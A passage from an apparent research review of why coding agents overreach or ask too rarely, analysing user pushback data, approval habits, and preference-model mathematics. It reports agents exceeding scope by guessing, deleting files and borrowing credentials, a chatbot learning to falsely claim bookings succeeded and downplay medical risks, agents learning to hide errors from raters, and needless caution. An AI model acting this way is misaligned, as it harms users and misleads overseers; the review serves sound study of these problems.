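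Agents may ask questions too rarely to attract many complaints about them. In the September 2026 release of SWE-chat, which covers almost 18,000 sessions, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns. Users interrupted it in 4.5% of turns and pushed back in another 45.7%. Even if every question had annoyed the user, questions could account for only a small part of this pushback. However, the 3% figure appears to include only questions asked through a special tool, so it may exclude those at the end of ordinary replies.

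A user who corrects an agent in nearly half of all turns is not necessarily unhappy in nearly half of them. Baumann and colleagues count it as pushback when a developer supplies missing information or redirects the work, which is a normal part of writing software with an agent. They also rate 87.5% of the sessions at 50 or higher on a 100-point scale of success. (Their findings are not independent of Tang and colleagues', who took more than a quarter of their sessions from an earlier release of SWE-chat.)

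If agents rarely ask questions, feedback contains little direct information about how users react to being asked. There could still be a penalty for asking, since a user might dislike each question without saying so, or paid raters might favor answers over questions before an agent is released. But records of real coding sessions have not yet shown the steady complaints that the hypothesis describes.

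### Training on finished tasks

Automatic tests can also teach an agent to act instead of asking, which is another possible explanation for overreach. If an agent gets a reward of 1 for passing the tests and 0 for failing them or stopping to ask, the action threshold is 0, because *b* and *u* in its formula are both 0. Any attempt that has some chance of passing then earns more on average than asking.

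With the ratings in the file example, user feedback alone gives a threshold of 40%. If training gives tests and feedback equal weight, a success earns 1 on average, a failure −0.5 and a question −0.1, so the threshold is 0.4/1.5, or about 27%. Here user feedback makes the agent more cautious than tests alone would, even though 40% is far below the 94% that would serve the user. An agent could therefore overreach often even while user feedback was restraining it.

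The behaviour of current agents fits this explanation. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tested five combinations of agent and model on tasks whose instructions left out important details. The agents mostly guessed rather than failing, and between 55.8% and 67.8% of runs crossed at least one boundary. Hints about how much damage an action could do barely reduced the agents' willingness to act. Training with a reward that didn't depend on how severe the damage was would produce this behaviour, but such a reward could come from either automatic tests or thumbs ratings.

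In a much smaller experiment, three coding setups made nine attempts at a feature request that did not say whether a new rule should apply to one part of a program or all of it. In five attempts, the agent stopped to ask. In the other four, it guessed, two each way, and the code passed every test. Nobody had decided which answer was right, so the tests could not penalise a wrong guess. Nine attempts at one request are too few to show how often this happens, but they show that a score based on tests can count a guess as a success. The tests checked only that the program's existing features still worked, so they would also have passed if the agent had stopped to ask and left the code unchanged. A reward would have favoured the guesses only if it also required the agent to add the feature.

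Tang and colleagues also suspect that training rewards correct code and finished work more than obeying developers' constraints, which is harder to measure. Between February 2025 and April 2026, the share of complaints about faulty code fell and the share about broken constraints rose. This is weak evidence, since one share must rise if another falls, and the total rate of complaints per turn also fell. The share classified as overreach fell too, which would be unexpected if feedback were steadily making agents bolder, but some overreach is classified as broken constraints instead.

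A company could also discourage questions, even if no user had complained about one, by rewarding its agent when users step in less often. Nanda and colleagues built a system that watches Meta's coding agent and sends it corrections while it works. They count it as an improvement that engineers had to step in 4.2% less often per session. Corrections sometimes led an agent that had strayed from the request to stop and consult the user. The researchers accept that these corrections were justified, but call the extra turns for the user "not ideal".

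Agents do not seem to need to overreach to finish tasks. In OverEager-Gen, OpenHands had the lowest rates of overreach and completed 74.8% of its tasks, compared with 69.9% for Claude Code, although the OpenHands figures exclude runs that exceeded the time limit. But tests give an agent the same credit for finishing a task whether or not its method was authorised.

Training agents to pass tests explains some kinds of overreach better than others. Tests reward an agent for guessing what an unclear request means, or for borrowing credentials when it has no other way to finish. They don't reward it for deleting an unused configuration file or adding infrastructure that nobody requested, and such extras might make a test fail. If a reward teaches agents to add extras, it more likely comes from people who are impressed by thorough work. Agents might also learn to add them by imitating example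 answers that did more than the user asked. Many complaints in Tang and colleagues' study are about extras, so training on tests is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

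## How much autonomy users grant and prefer

Pushback in coding logs shows what users complain about. Other evidence covers what they allow an agent to do, what they say they want from it, and how they rate it after using it. These don't always match. For example, a developer may let an agent run any command because approving each one is tedious, and still be angry when it deletes the wrong file.

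### What users permit

Until August 2026, Claude Code by default asked users to approve each action, though they could switch to automatic approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that in late 2025 and early 2026, users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full auto-approval in about 20% of their sessions. Users with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic explains that new users check each action beforehand and so rarely need to stop the agent midway, while experienced users let it run and step in when something goes wrong. Experienced users may also give it harder tasks.

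These figures don't show that experience makes people want more autonomy. Because manual approval was the default, some users may have taken a while to change a setting they never liked. People who disliked the agent's initiative may also have stopped using it long before their 750th session, leaving a more willing group. Auto-approval removes the pause before each command without widening the scope of the request. A user who turns it on while the agent fixes a test has not asked the agent to delete the configuration file.

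The reasons users interrupt Claude only partly show how much autonomy they prefer. Anthropic had Claude classify 500,000 interruptions. In 32%, the user was supplying missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, Claude was "slow, hanging, or excessive", a category that combines delay with doing too much. In another 7%, users wanted to take the next step themselves, such as testing or deploying the code, which suggests that some people want to keep certain steps even if the agent could do them well.

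Claude Code also stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. So agents may ask more often than the SWE-chat count suggests, which would give users more chances to reward or punish them for asking.

### Approval out of habit

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). They are more selective about the plans Claude presents for its work, rejecting 39% of them. Most permission prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, so the high approval rate doesn't by itself show that users are careless.

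To find out how closely people read permission prompts, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in a test environment. One permission prompt in each session showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after they had seen 50 or more prompts.

Developers might be more careful with their own projects than the testers were in an environment where they had nothing to lose. Anthropic also had a product to promote, since it published the results to explain why it was replacing most prompts with "auto mode", an automated check that blocked 89% of the same commands.

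Even so, the figures suggest that an approval is weak evidence of what a user wants. If 90% of the commands an agent proposes are acceptable, and users approve 97% of those and 86% of the dangerous ones, then an approval raises the chance that a command was acceptable only from 90% to 91%. A company that rewarded its agent for every approved action would be rewarding almost everything the agent proposed. This problem is separate from outcome bias, since users approve a command before they see its result.

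The same data are good evidence that users find repeated permission requests burdensome. Anthropic reports that 62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands (instructions typed to the operating system). A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. But the requests come from the software around the model, and annoyed users can change a setting instead of giving the model a bad rating, so their annoyance may never enter the training data as a penalty for asking.

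### Asking only when it matters

Experiments can separate people's preferences from the effects of habit and default settings. In *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had 450 Americans use an agent that wrote messages for them in a simulated group chat with colleagues or relatives. Participants first supplied real personal information, including things they did not want the others in the chat to know.

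Some participants had to approve every message before the agent sent it. Others could only watch as it sent everything. For the rest, the agent sent most messages without asking but held back any that seemed to contain sensitive information. The researchers also varied how much of the personal information the agent could use.

When the agent could use all of it, people trusted the agent that asked only about sensitive messages more than the one that asked every time, by an estimated 0.49 points, and worried less about their privacy. Their trust in the fully autonomous agent did not differ significantly from their trust in the one that asked every time.

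People felt more in control when the agent asked selectively, although they had less control than those who approved every message. Slightly more of them also noticed that the agent had revealed something private (68%, compared with 62% of those who approved every message and 58% of those who could only watch). But each group had only 50 people, so the difference between 68% and 62% is three people.

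In *Why Bother Me Again?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) gathered this and other evidence on how people want assistants to behave. In an experiment by He and colleagues, approving each action as an agent worked took more effort and did not increase trust. In written scenarios by Adam and colleagues, however, people were more willing to accept an AI's help if they kept the final say. People may value the right to approve actions more than they enjoy using it repeatedly, though the two studies used different tasks.

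Li and colleagues also describe a study in which Pu and colleagues had students write code with several versions of an assistant. The students found the versions that sent messages and edited code unasked more disruptive than one that only answered requests, and they were less aware of what the AI was doing when using them. But those versions also felt more like a partner. Which version users rate higher could therefore depend on whether they are asked about disruption or partnership.

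### Good work or the right to decide

In *Foundations of Proactive Agents*, Oh, Do and colleagues (2026) asked 30 people, mostly students, to choose between an agent that respected the user's wishes about when to ask first and one that did better work. Participants read scenarios and imagined they were the user. In one scenario, the user wants the agent to book a session for reviewing three foreign phrases, but to get confirmation before adding it to the calendar. One agent adds the session without asking and includes complete notes. The other asks first, but its notes leave out the meaning of one phrase.

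When the user had required approval, participants chose the agent that asked for it in 68.3% of 60 comparisons, even though its work was poorer. When the user had instead told the agent to go ahead without asking, one agent did so but produced incomplete work, while the other completed the work but asked for approval anyway. Participants chose the agent that obeyed in only 15.0% of comparisons. Most were therefore willing to accept a needless question, but not an unauthorised action, to get slightly better work.

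This doesn't fit well with the idea that feedback penalises caution more reliably than overreach. But almost a third of the choices favoured the agent that overstepped, even though the other agent's only fault was a small omission. If asking had left the task undone, more people might have accepted the overreach.

When both agents did equally good work, participants chose the one that followed the user's wishes in 88.3% of comparisons. They did so about as often when they personally would have wanted something different. This suggests people can judge an agent by someone else's instructions, at least when those instructions are explicit, which is encouraging for companies that use paid raters.

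Oh and colleagues also tested how people react to overreach that does no harm. Participants read logs of an agent's work over a simulated week and rated their trust in it from 1 to 5 at three points. The agent always completed its tasks correctly but did not always follow the user's instructions about when to ask. Average trust fell by 1.86 points when the agent stopped following those instructions and rose by only 1.27 when it started following them again. One participant saw no major harm but wrote that "my trust declined because it handled things differently from what was requested".

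This is evidence against the claim that users forgive overreach if the result is good. However, the user in the scenario had told the agent twice to ask first, and the questionnaire asked participants whether it had done so. They could hardly miss the violation, but real users might. Every task also turned out well, so the study can't show whether a bad result would have reduced trust in the agent even more. Too much asking also put off one participant, who stopped trusting an agent that kept requesting approval after the user had told it not to.

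Some companies may use language models in place of human raters, and these could miss the objection altogether. Oh and colleagues had language models rate how much a user would trust various agents in simulated tasks. The ratings had a correlation of 0.70 with the quality of the agents' work but only 0.23 with whether the agents had shown the degree of initiative the user wanted. (A correlation of 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship.)

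Timing mattered too. Participants would accept correct but unrequested help in only 26.7% of cases if it competed with what they were doing, but in 97.8% of cases if the agent worked overnight, even though the overnight result needed correcting. An agent could therefore get a poor rating for taking initiative only because it acted at a bad time.

### Useful questions and needless ones

The hypothesis holds that users complain mildly nearly every time an agent underreaches. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested how people react to clarifying questions. In the study, 180 people each used an assistant for three everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock or an apartment. Half got an answer straight away, while the other half first answered two questions about their preferences.

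The researchers assembled all the answers from prepared paragraphs. Two of the three answers each person saw broke one of the stated requirements. One smart lock plan, for example, had a two-week delivery time when the user needed the lock installed within a week.

| | With questions | Without questions |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the assistant (out of 7) | 5.3 | 4.9 |
| Average time spent reviewing an answer | 55 seconds | 81 seconds |
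| Answers accepted unchanged | 60% | 46% |
| Correct answers accepted unchanged | 76% | 61% |
| Flawed answers accepted unchanged | 52% | 39% |
| Flawed answers where the person reported the error | 30% | 38% |

All of these differences are statistically significant except the last. The effect on satisfaction is small, at about a quarter of a standard deviation. Some of it may come from better answers rather than the questions themselves, because the assistant followed the preferences people had just given, while people who were not asked got options chosen at random.

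The assistant's questions also led people to accept flawed answers more often. People were less likely to report an error about something the assistant had asked about (23%) than an error about something else (37%). Zheng and colleagues suggest that people may regard a matter as settled once they have discussed it.

If a company counted every answer accepted unchanged as a success, these results would favour asking, even when the answer that followed was wrong. That would push an agent to ask more, whereas the hypothesis predicts that feedback teaches it to overstep. Cursor's Composer also learned to ask too much, but because asking avoided a penalty, not because users liked the questions.

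Participants in the study rated its questions about 8 out of 10 for usefulness and said they took little effort to answer. This does not show that people welcome every question, because the researchers drafted 54 and kept the 18 that seemed most likely to affect the recommendation. Participants also did not have to stop other work to answer, as a developer might when an agent halts halfway through a task.

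Li and colleagues cite two studies in which Zou and colleagues tested search engines that asked users clarifying questions of varying quality. Users were most satisfied when they answered a useful question, but they rated searches with a poor question below searches with none. These results and the permission settings in Claude Code support a narrower claim than the hypothesis: people dislike needless or repetitive questions, but not questions in general.

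An agent can learn to treat useful and needless questions differently only if it can tell them apart. Suppose a useful question scores 0.2, a needless one −0.6, a success 1 and a failure −1. Where a question would be useful, the agent does better by acting without asking if its chance of success is above 60%. Where a question would be needless, that threshold is 20%. If the agent can't tell which is which, and half of its questions are needless, a question scores −0.2 on average and the threshold is 40% in both cases. The agent then asks too few useful questions and too many needless ones.

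### How much people differ

In *Controlling Proactive Multimodal AI*, Khan, Ali and Huang (2026) built SpotMe, a browser extension that watches the user's screen and listens to them think aloud. About every 15 seconds, it decides whether to stay silent, ask if the user wants help, or help directly. Sixteen people used it to explore public data on deaths caused by US police. They then reviewed its reasons for acting or staying silent, and set their own limits on what it could observe and how far it could intervene.

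Most of the 16 users were happy with SpotMe overall, and 13 rated it at least 5 out of 7 for choosing appropriate moments to step in. But their comments varied widely. One appreciated getting a hint when they needed one. Another felt "pressure" and "self-consciousness" when SpotMe responded to a half-formed thought. A third wanted it to look further ahead, to the "next step to the next step".

Participants also disagreed about SpotMe's silence. One had wanted it to confirm that a step was complete, but after reading its reason for saying nothing, decided that not being "spoon fed" was good. Another understood a similar reason and still wanted the confirmation. Some thought SpotMe was slow and had not realised that its silence was intentional, so a complaint about silence may actually be about delay.

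Preferences also changed from moment to moment. One participant accepted SpotMe's silence on one occasion but objected to it on another. In an earlier trial, a researcher posed as the AI and offered unrequested help to 14 other people, who responded positively to 38 of the 70 offers.

Some participants let SpotMe keep watching and listening but limited it to asking or staying silent. People can therefore give an agent access to information without wanting it to act on that information. These studies are small, and Khan and colleagues recruited partly through their own contacts. Participants also chose their settings after a single 90-minute session and might not keep them.

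### One policy for many users

Companies usually train one model for all of these people, so feedback from users who want different things can produce behaviour that suits none of them. Suppose half of an agent's users dislike being asked, so a question gets a reward of −0.6, and the other half like it, so a question gets 0.2. With the same rewards for success and failure as before, the agent should act without asking the first group when its chance of success is above 20%, and the second group when it is above 60%. If the agent can't tell the groups apart, it learns a single threshold of 40%. It then asks the first group about an action with a 30% chance of success, when they would rather it went ahead, and takes an action with a 50% chance for the second group, when they would rather it asked.

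The average also depends on who supplies the feedback. If training counts every session equally, somebody with 750 sessions has 15 times as much influence as somebody with 50. In Claude Code, these heavy users also turn on auto-approval most often. In the example, half of the users dislike questions. If that half supplied 80% of the feedback, the threshold would fall from 40% to 28%.

A single model can treat users differently if it knows what they want. But in a test by Li and colleagues, agents were bad at learning users' preferences from experience. Each agent worked for four simulated users in 99 sessions over four simulated months. The users revealed their preferences through their reactions, and might want the agent to act more autonomously at work than at home.

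Agents with memory systems that searched past sessions did no better than agents with no memory. Keeping notes in files helped, but agents then applied preferences where they didn't belong. Even when agents had the right preference available, they often fell back on their usual behaviour, so the defaults they learn in training still matter.

In simulated tasks designed by Oh and colleagues, agents were cautious by default. The best model, Claude Opus 5, showed the degree of initiative the user wanted only 52.4% of the time. Across all the models, agents did better with users who wanted to review their work than with users who wanted them to act alone, because they were reluctant to do so. This is the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts, although the test included several small models and covered everyday tasks such as shopping as well as professional work.

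## What a preference model learns from these judgments

Much of the feedback described so far would reach an agent through a preference model trained on people's choices between two responses. A choice records which response won, but not how much better it was or why. The model's scores can therefore favour risky initiative even if every rater chooses sensibly. Two calculations illustrate how this could happen, though nobody has measured the percentages they use.

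### When the model scores only the action

Suppose raters compare two runs from the running example, one in which the agent deletes the configuration file and one in which it asks first. The raters know whether the deletion broke the billing, but the preference model receives only the session log, which ends before the billing job runs. In 95 of 100 comparisons, the deletion does no harm and the rater prefers it. In the other five, it breaks the billing and the rater prefers the run in which the agent asks first.

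In the session logs, the harmful deletions look the same as the harmless ones, so the preference model has to give them the same score. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap between two scores is the natural logarithm of the odds that one response beats the other. The odds here are 95 to 5 in favor of deleting the file, so deletion scores higher by ln 19, or about 2.9.

Suppose a harmless deletion is worth 1 to the user, a broken billing job is worth −50, and a question is worth 0. The 100 deletions then total 95 − 250 = −155, an average of −1.55 each. The preference model still scores deleting the file 2.9 higher than asking. The gap would be the same if a failure were worth −5 or −5 million, because the calculation uses only the number of failures.

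If raters always prefer a success to a question and a question to a failure, these scores favour acting whenever it has more than a 50% chance of success. Acting serves the user better than asking only when that chance is above 50/51, or about 98%.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects raters' choices but is missing from the preference model's input. Its example is a chatbot that advises school students on applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which are US aid for students from poorer families, so the chatbot learns to mention the grants less. Most users benefit slightly, but the students who need the money lose a great deal. The five users with broken billing are in the same position as those students.

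Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when there is hidden context, a Bradley-Terry model ranks responses by their Borda count, which is the average probability of beating the other responses. This matches a ranking by average value to users if hidden context makes the value of every response vary in the same way. Asking and acting don't meet that condition, because a question turns out much the same each time, whereas a deletion usually helps a little and occasionally does great harm. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the average value from such comparisons, however many there are.

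The Borda count also depends on which responses the raters compare. If they also see a third run, in which the agent stops with the test still failing, they always rank it below the run that fixes the test and asks about the file, but they rank it below the deletion only when the deletion does no harm. If raters compare each pair equally often, deleting the file now needs more than a 67% chance of success to score higher than asking, up from 50%, although no rater's preference between the two has changed. At a 60% chance of success, deleting the file would beat each alternative in most comparisons and still score lower than asking. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a survey of how learning systems combine people's preferences, describes this as a known weakness of the Borda count, though it happens to favour caution in this example.

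### When the model sees the result

Companies could avoid the first problem by including the result in the preference model's input. The model could then give different scores to a harmless deletion, a harmful one and a question. Suppose raters prefer the harmless deletion to the question 80% of the time, and the question to the harmful deletion 99% of the time. If the question scores 0, the harmless deletion scores ln 4, or about 1.4, and the harmful one scores −ln 99, or about −4.6.

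Acting then earns more than asking on average when

1.39*p* − 4.60(1 − *p*) > 0, which gives *p* > 77%.

This threshold is higher than the 62% that the same raters' choices would produce if the preference model could not see the result, but far below the 98% chance of success needed for deleting the file to benefit the user on average. An agent with a 90% chance of success would earn an average score of about 0.8 by deleting the file, while the user would lose 4.1 on average.

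Stronger agreement about the disaster would not close the gap. To reach 98% with the other figure unchanged, raters could prefer the disaster to the question only about once in 10³⁰ comparisons. No company could collect enough comparisons to confirm a rate that low.

The threshold also depends on how consistently raters prefer a harmless deletion to a question. In every row of the table below, raters prefer the question to the disaster 99% of the time, and the user needs a threshold of 98%.

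| How often raters prefer a harmless deletion to a question | Threshold the scores produce |
|---|---|
| 52% | 98% |
| 60% | 92% |
| 80% | 77% |
| 95% | 61% |
| 99% | 50% |

The scores serve the user only when raters are almost indifferent between the harmless deletion and the question. The hypothesis instead predicts that raters will complain mildly about caution nearly every time. If 99% of raters slightly prefer not to be asked, that preference counts as much as their preference for avoiding the disaster.

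### Consistent preferences and strong ones

A preference can be consistent without being strong. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) compare correcting an obvious spelling mistake with correcting dangerous medical advice. Nearly everyone would prefer the corrected version in both cases, so the Bradley-Terry formula gives the two corrections equal importance. They prove that no training method relying only on such choices can always find the model people would most prefer.

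*ResponseRank* (2025) argues that choices do contain information about how strong a preference is. If people choose as the Bradley-Terry formula assumes, they are more consistent when the difference between two responses is larger. They would choose the better response about 52% of the time for a gain of 0.1, and avoid the worse one about 99% of the time for a loss 50 times as large. These figures would give the correct threshold of 98%. Lambert similarly calls the formula a useful approximation that often works well.

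The disagreement is therefore about whether people judge inconsistently when little is at stake. They may do so when two answers are almost equally good. But people can reliably spot spelling mistakes without caring much about them, and they could spot needless questions just as reliably.

Whitfill and Slocum also point out that preference datasets usually contain only one comparison for each pair of responses. A single choice cannot show whether 60% or 99% of raters would have made it. The preference model has to estimate that share from similar comparisons.

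To measure the strength of preferences directly, Whitfill and Slocum asked five people how much they would pay to replace one chatbot response with another, for more than 25,000 pairs. A model trained on these amounts predicted new ones with 56% less squared error than a model trained only on choices. Some of this advantage is expected, because the first model was trained on the same kind of answer it had to predict. But the gap is large enough to suggest that the choices left out much of the information about strength. The raters paid no real money and judged ordinary chatbot answers, so their prices don't show how they would value a lost database.

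Raters may also choose inconsistently for reasons unrelated to how close two responses are. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that raters sometimes have no settled opinion and make one up on the spot. When they removed the most inconsistent raters from existing data, the majority's view of whether a response was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. If raters can easily see that an agent finished the task but find it hard to judge whether it exceeded its scope, the preference model will learn a weak penalty for overreach even if the raters care about it.

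### Traits that accompany good work

If runs that make unrequested deletions win more often for other reasons, such as fixing the test, the preference model can learn to reward the deletions too, because the label records only which run won.

Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, tested this with a harmless trait. They trained a small language model to use the word "AI" in its better answers, but not its worse ones, when a prompt contained the phrase "can you". Another language model, GPT-4.1, ranked the answers by how helpful and harmless they were. The researchers then trained a preference model on pairs of the best and worst answers to each prompt.

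In 41.2% of the pairs GPT-4.1 judged, only the preferred answer mentioned AI, and in 0.12% only the rejected one did. For human raters, the figures were 36.1% and 1.3%. When two answers were otherwise similar, GPT-4.1 preferred the one without "AI" 79.4% of the time. But the preference model trained on its judgments learned the opposite preference, giving the higher score to the answer with "AI" in 76.9% of similar pairs.

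Training the language model against these scores raised the share of its answers that mentioned AI from 19.4% to 100%. Generating 16 answers and keeping the highest-scoring one raised the share from 20% to 60%. Hahm and colleagues found the same effect with nine other traits, including promoting Coca-Cola and asking users for information or resources. When the answers with the trait were only slightly better, keeping the highest-scoring of 16 still tripled the trait's frequency, from 11.0% to 33.2%. When they were no better, the frequency did not rise.

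The effect can occur even when the preference model isn't faulty. Four other preference models, trained on different data, favoured answers without the word when everything else was similar. Using them to select the best answer still made the word more common, because the answers that contained it were better in other ways. Similarly, a preference model might deduct 0.5 when an agent uses credentials without permission and add 2 when it finishes the job. A run that misused the credentials to finish the job would then score 1.5 more than one that stopped before finishing.

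How much this matters for agents depends on whether overreach accompanies good work. The two occur together when an agent can finish a task only by exceeding its scope, as when GPT-5.6 Sol borrowed credentials to restart a job. An agent that can finish within its scope, as OpenHands usually did in OverEager-Gen, can do good work without overreaching. Raters might also reward a run for its thoroughness even if it includes unwanted extras.

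Hahm and colleagues built the link between the word and quality into their model and leave open whether such links arise in ordinary training. They also used scores from the biased preference model to train two models that lacked the link. The word still became more common, but by much less, rising from 10.0% to 21.4% of answers in one model and from 11.0% to 15.0% in the other. A biased preference model can therefore spread a trait without this link, but the trait increased most when the model being trained already produced it mainly in its better answers.

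Three preference models designed to ignore irrelevant traits did not solve the problem. The word appeared in at most 59% of answers with one model and 67% with another, but the answers also improved less. With the third, both answer quality and use of the word increased freely. Penalising overreach could similarly limit improvement if the preference model cannot distinguish overreach from good work.

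### Do preference models overrate initiative?

No published study appears to have tested preference models on pairs of agent runs that differ only in whether the agent exceeded its scope. Several 2026 papers report similar tests.

*Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether preference models and general language models could pick the better of two complete runs by agents using tools. In some of the worse runs, the agent made unnecessary tool calls, and in others it gave up too soon or refused a harmless request. All the models had substantial difficulty, and their accuracy fell sharply on long runs. Since overreach is often one action among many, a preference model could easily miss it. But an unnecessary tool call can still be within an agent's scope, and the overall accuracy doesn't show whether the errors favoured too much action or too little.

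*Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) argues that models scoring one run at a time often misrank runs with similar endings. An agent that refuses from the start to enter a password may get about the same score as one that opens the login page and stops just before entering it. Similar scores would protect the careful agent from an unfair penalty, but would not reward its caution.

Raters do like some unrequested help. *ProactBench* (Harfi, Salimi and colleagues, 2026) had people compare a model's ordinary replies with replies it wrote when instructed on how to offer useful extra help. In one scenario, a user has finished preparing for an event and is about to load the car. A good reply suggests packing in reverse order, so that the things needed first come out first. Raters preferred the more proactive replies in 80% of 144 comparisons, excluding ties. In the Bradley-Terry formula, that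 is a lead of about 1.4, the same as for the harmless deletion above.

But these replies only gave advice, which the user could ignore, and the alternative was an ordinary reply, not a request for permission. They show that raters can reward initiative within a conversation, which a preference model might extend to an agent's actions, but they don't show that raters would welcome an action outside the agent's scope.

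Older evidence suggests that preference models penalise expressions of doubt. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), a preference model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03 and hedged ones −1.86. Human raters also favoured plain statements, choosing hedged ones 9% less often. An agent that reported "I deleted an unused file" could therefore score higher than one that admitted it had not been able to check every program that might use the file, whether or not the deletion was wise.

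*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) cites research in which raters also rewarded length, an assertive tone and agreement with the user, although they hadn't been asked to judge these. Preference models can exaggerate such preferences. The four models tested in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) favoured jargon and vague statements much more than people did, though they favoured agreeable answers about as much as people did. So even if users only slightly prefer initiative, a preference model trained on their choices might prefer it more strongly.

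Some companies and researchers may train agents to ask questions without a preference model. *When and What to Ask* (2026) sets the rewards by hand. A model gains up to 1 point for a useful question, loses 0.8 for a question that misses the point, and loses 2 for answering before it has the information it needs, so even a useless question is penalized less than a premature answer.

Hand-written rewards can have the opposite bias. *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (2026) uses a formula to estimate how dissatisfied a user would be with a chatbot's questions and assumptions. The paper reports that a simple version of the formula would penalise questions more than assumptions, which would encourage the model to guess. It therefore reduces the penalty for irrelevant questions early in a conversation and increases it as the user reveals more.

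The way researchers record ties can also matter. Zhang and colleagues had simulated users judge a clarifying question after seeing where it led, and counted ties as wins for the direct answer. This discourages needless questions, but a preference model trained on the labels could not distinguish ties from real wins. Suppose the question leads to a better result in 30% of comparisons, the direct answer is better in 10%, and the rest are ties. The direct answer then counts as the winner in 70% of comparisons and gets a lead of about 0.85, although the question was better three times as often as it was worse.

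### Raters who see only part of the run

Raters may also lack information that the agent has. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studied this with a mathematical model of an agent that installs software. The rater reads a log of the agent's commands and their output. The agent can try to install CUDA normally, try while hiding any error messages, or skip it.

If CUDA doesn't appear in the log, the rater can't tell whether the agent skipped it or tried it, failed and hid the error. A rater who thinks a hidden error is unlikely will prefer the clean log to one that shows an error. Training on that preference teaches the agent to hide errors. A sufficiently suspicious rater would not reward the agent for hiding them.

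But suspicion can also cause problems. In a second example, the agent has to install NumPy, a library for numerical work, and a successful installation normally leaves no message in the log. A rater who suspects that the agent skipped this step will reward it for producing a long, tedious log to prove otherwise, though too much trust may teach the agent to skip the installation.

Lang and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, if training on what raters see leads to a worse agent than training on what really happened, the agent must be making its work look better than it is, giving up too much to show that its work is good, or both. Small simulations with artificial raters mostly matched the predicted switching points. In three of the four cases they report, giving the training method the rater's beliefs about missing information led to the best behaviour.

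The user asked for both installations, so these examples involve no overreach. But the same reasoning applies to side effects that a rater can't see. Suppose 10% of deletions break the billing, and each breakage is a loss of 20 for the user. On average, a deletion is worth 0.9 − 2 = −1.1. A rater who sees only the passing test and assumes that 1% of deletions cause harm will value a deletion at 0.99 − 0.2 = 0.79 and prefer it to a question worth −0.2. A rater who assumes 10% will prefer the question.

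Hiding the result from raters therefore prevents outcome bias, but their judgments then depend on their assumptions about risk. Raters whose assumptions are accurate can judge correctly without seeing the result. Those who are too trusting will reward overreach, and those who are too suspicious may reward an agent for stopping to explain itself when it should be working.

### What raters think an agent can do

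*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* describes a similar problem with raters' beliefs about an agent's ability. In its example, a car can take a short, risky road along the edge of a cliff or a longer, safer road inland. The rater watches both trips in full, and the car arrives safely each time. A rater who overestimates the car's ability can still choose the cliff road, where the car may eventually go over the edge.

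The researchers tested this in a simulated grid with a goal worth 200 points, two cliff squares that subtracted 200, and a small penalty for each move. They varied how often the agent moved at random and how often the simulated raters thought it did. When the agent moved at random half the time, it averaged −7.4 points if the raters knew this and −8.5 if they assumed it never did, because it then learned to walk too close to the cliffs.

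Underestimating the agent lowered its score more than overestimating it did. An agent that never moved at random averaged 7.9 points with accurate raters, but only 1.7 to 3.5 with raters who thought it did. Such raters can teach an agent to be needlessly cautious. Overestimating an agent isn't always harmful, and it helped when the agent was slightly unreliable. When 10% of its moves were random, the agent averaged 3.1 points with raters who assumed it was perfect and 1.5 with accurate raters.

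A second experiment showed that real people's preferences depend on these beliefs. Participants compared pairs of videos of a simulated self-driving car. Each pair showed legal driving, one video faster and the other more cautious. Beforehand, some participants had watched the car drive well, while others had watched it drift across lanes and crash. Those who saw the crash preferred cautious driving more often. The effect was small but statistically significant in an analysis of 46 people per group that used only the answers they were extremely confident about. Neither group differed significantly from a third group that saw no introductory video.

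This suggests one way luck could encourage initiative. If a few harmless deletions make users think an agent is more careful than it is, they may prefer bolder runs in later comparisons. A visible failure would have the opposite effect. But the faster car had not gone against anyone's instructions, so the experiment doesn't show that confidence in an agent makes people more willing to let it exceed its scope.

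### Training on simulated users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* tests how training on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings affects a small chatbot. In one set of tasks, a user asked the chatbot to book something, such as a restaurant table or a flight. The booking tool failed, but the user could not see this.

Users tended to rate the chatbot badly when it mentioned the booking error. Over a few rounds of training, it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, although the tool's error message included an explicit instruction not to give false information. It also learned to ask whether the user really wanted to go, or to carry on as if nothing had happened.

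An honest report of failure resembles a request for permission in that both tell the user the work is not done. The experiment shows that penalising such messages can teach a model to avoid them. The chatbot avoided them by lying, not by taking unauthorised steps to complete the booking. But it had no other way to complete the booking, so the experiment could not show whether a more capable agent would overstep instead.

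Another set of tasks comes closer to judging by results. Simulated users asked for advice about something risky, such as skipping a dose of medicine after an organ transplant. If they went ahead, the simulation gave them a good experience, and they often rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The chatbot learned to play down the dangers. The simulation left out the later harm, much as an agent's training data may leave out a broken billing job. But the researchers made the risky choice feel good at first, so the result doesn't show how often real users would reward such advice.

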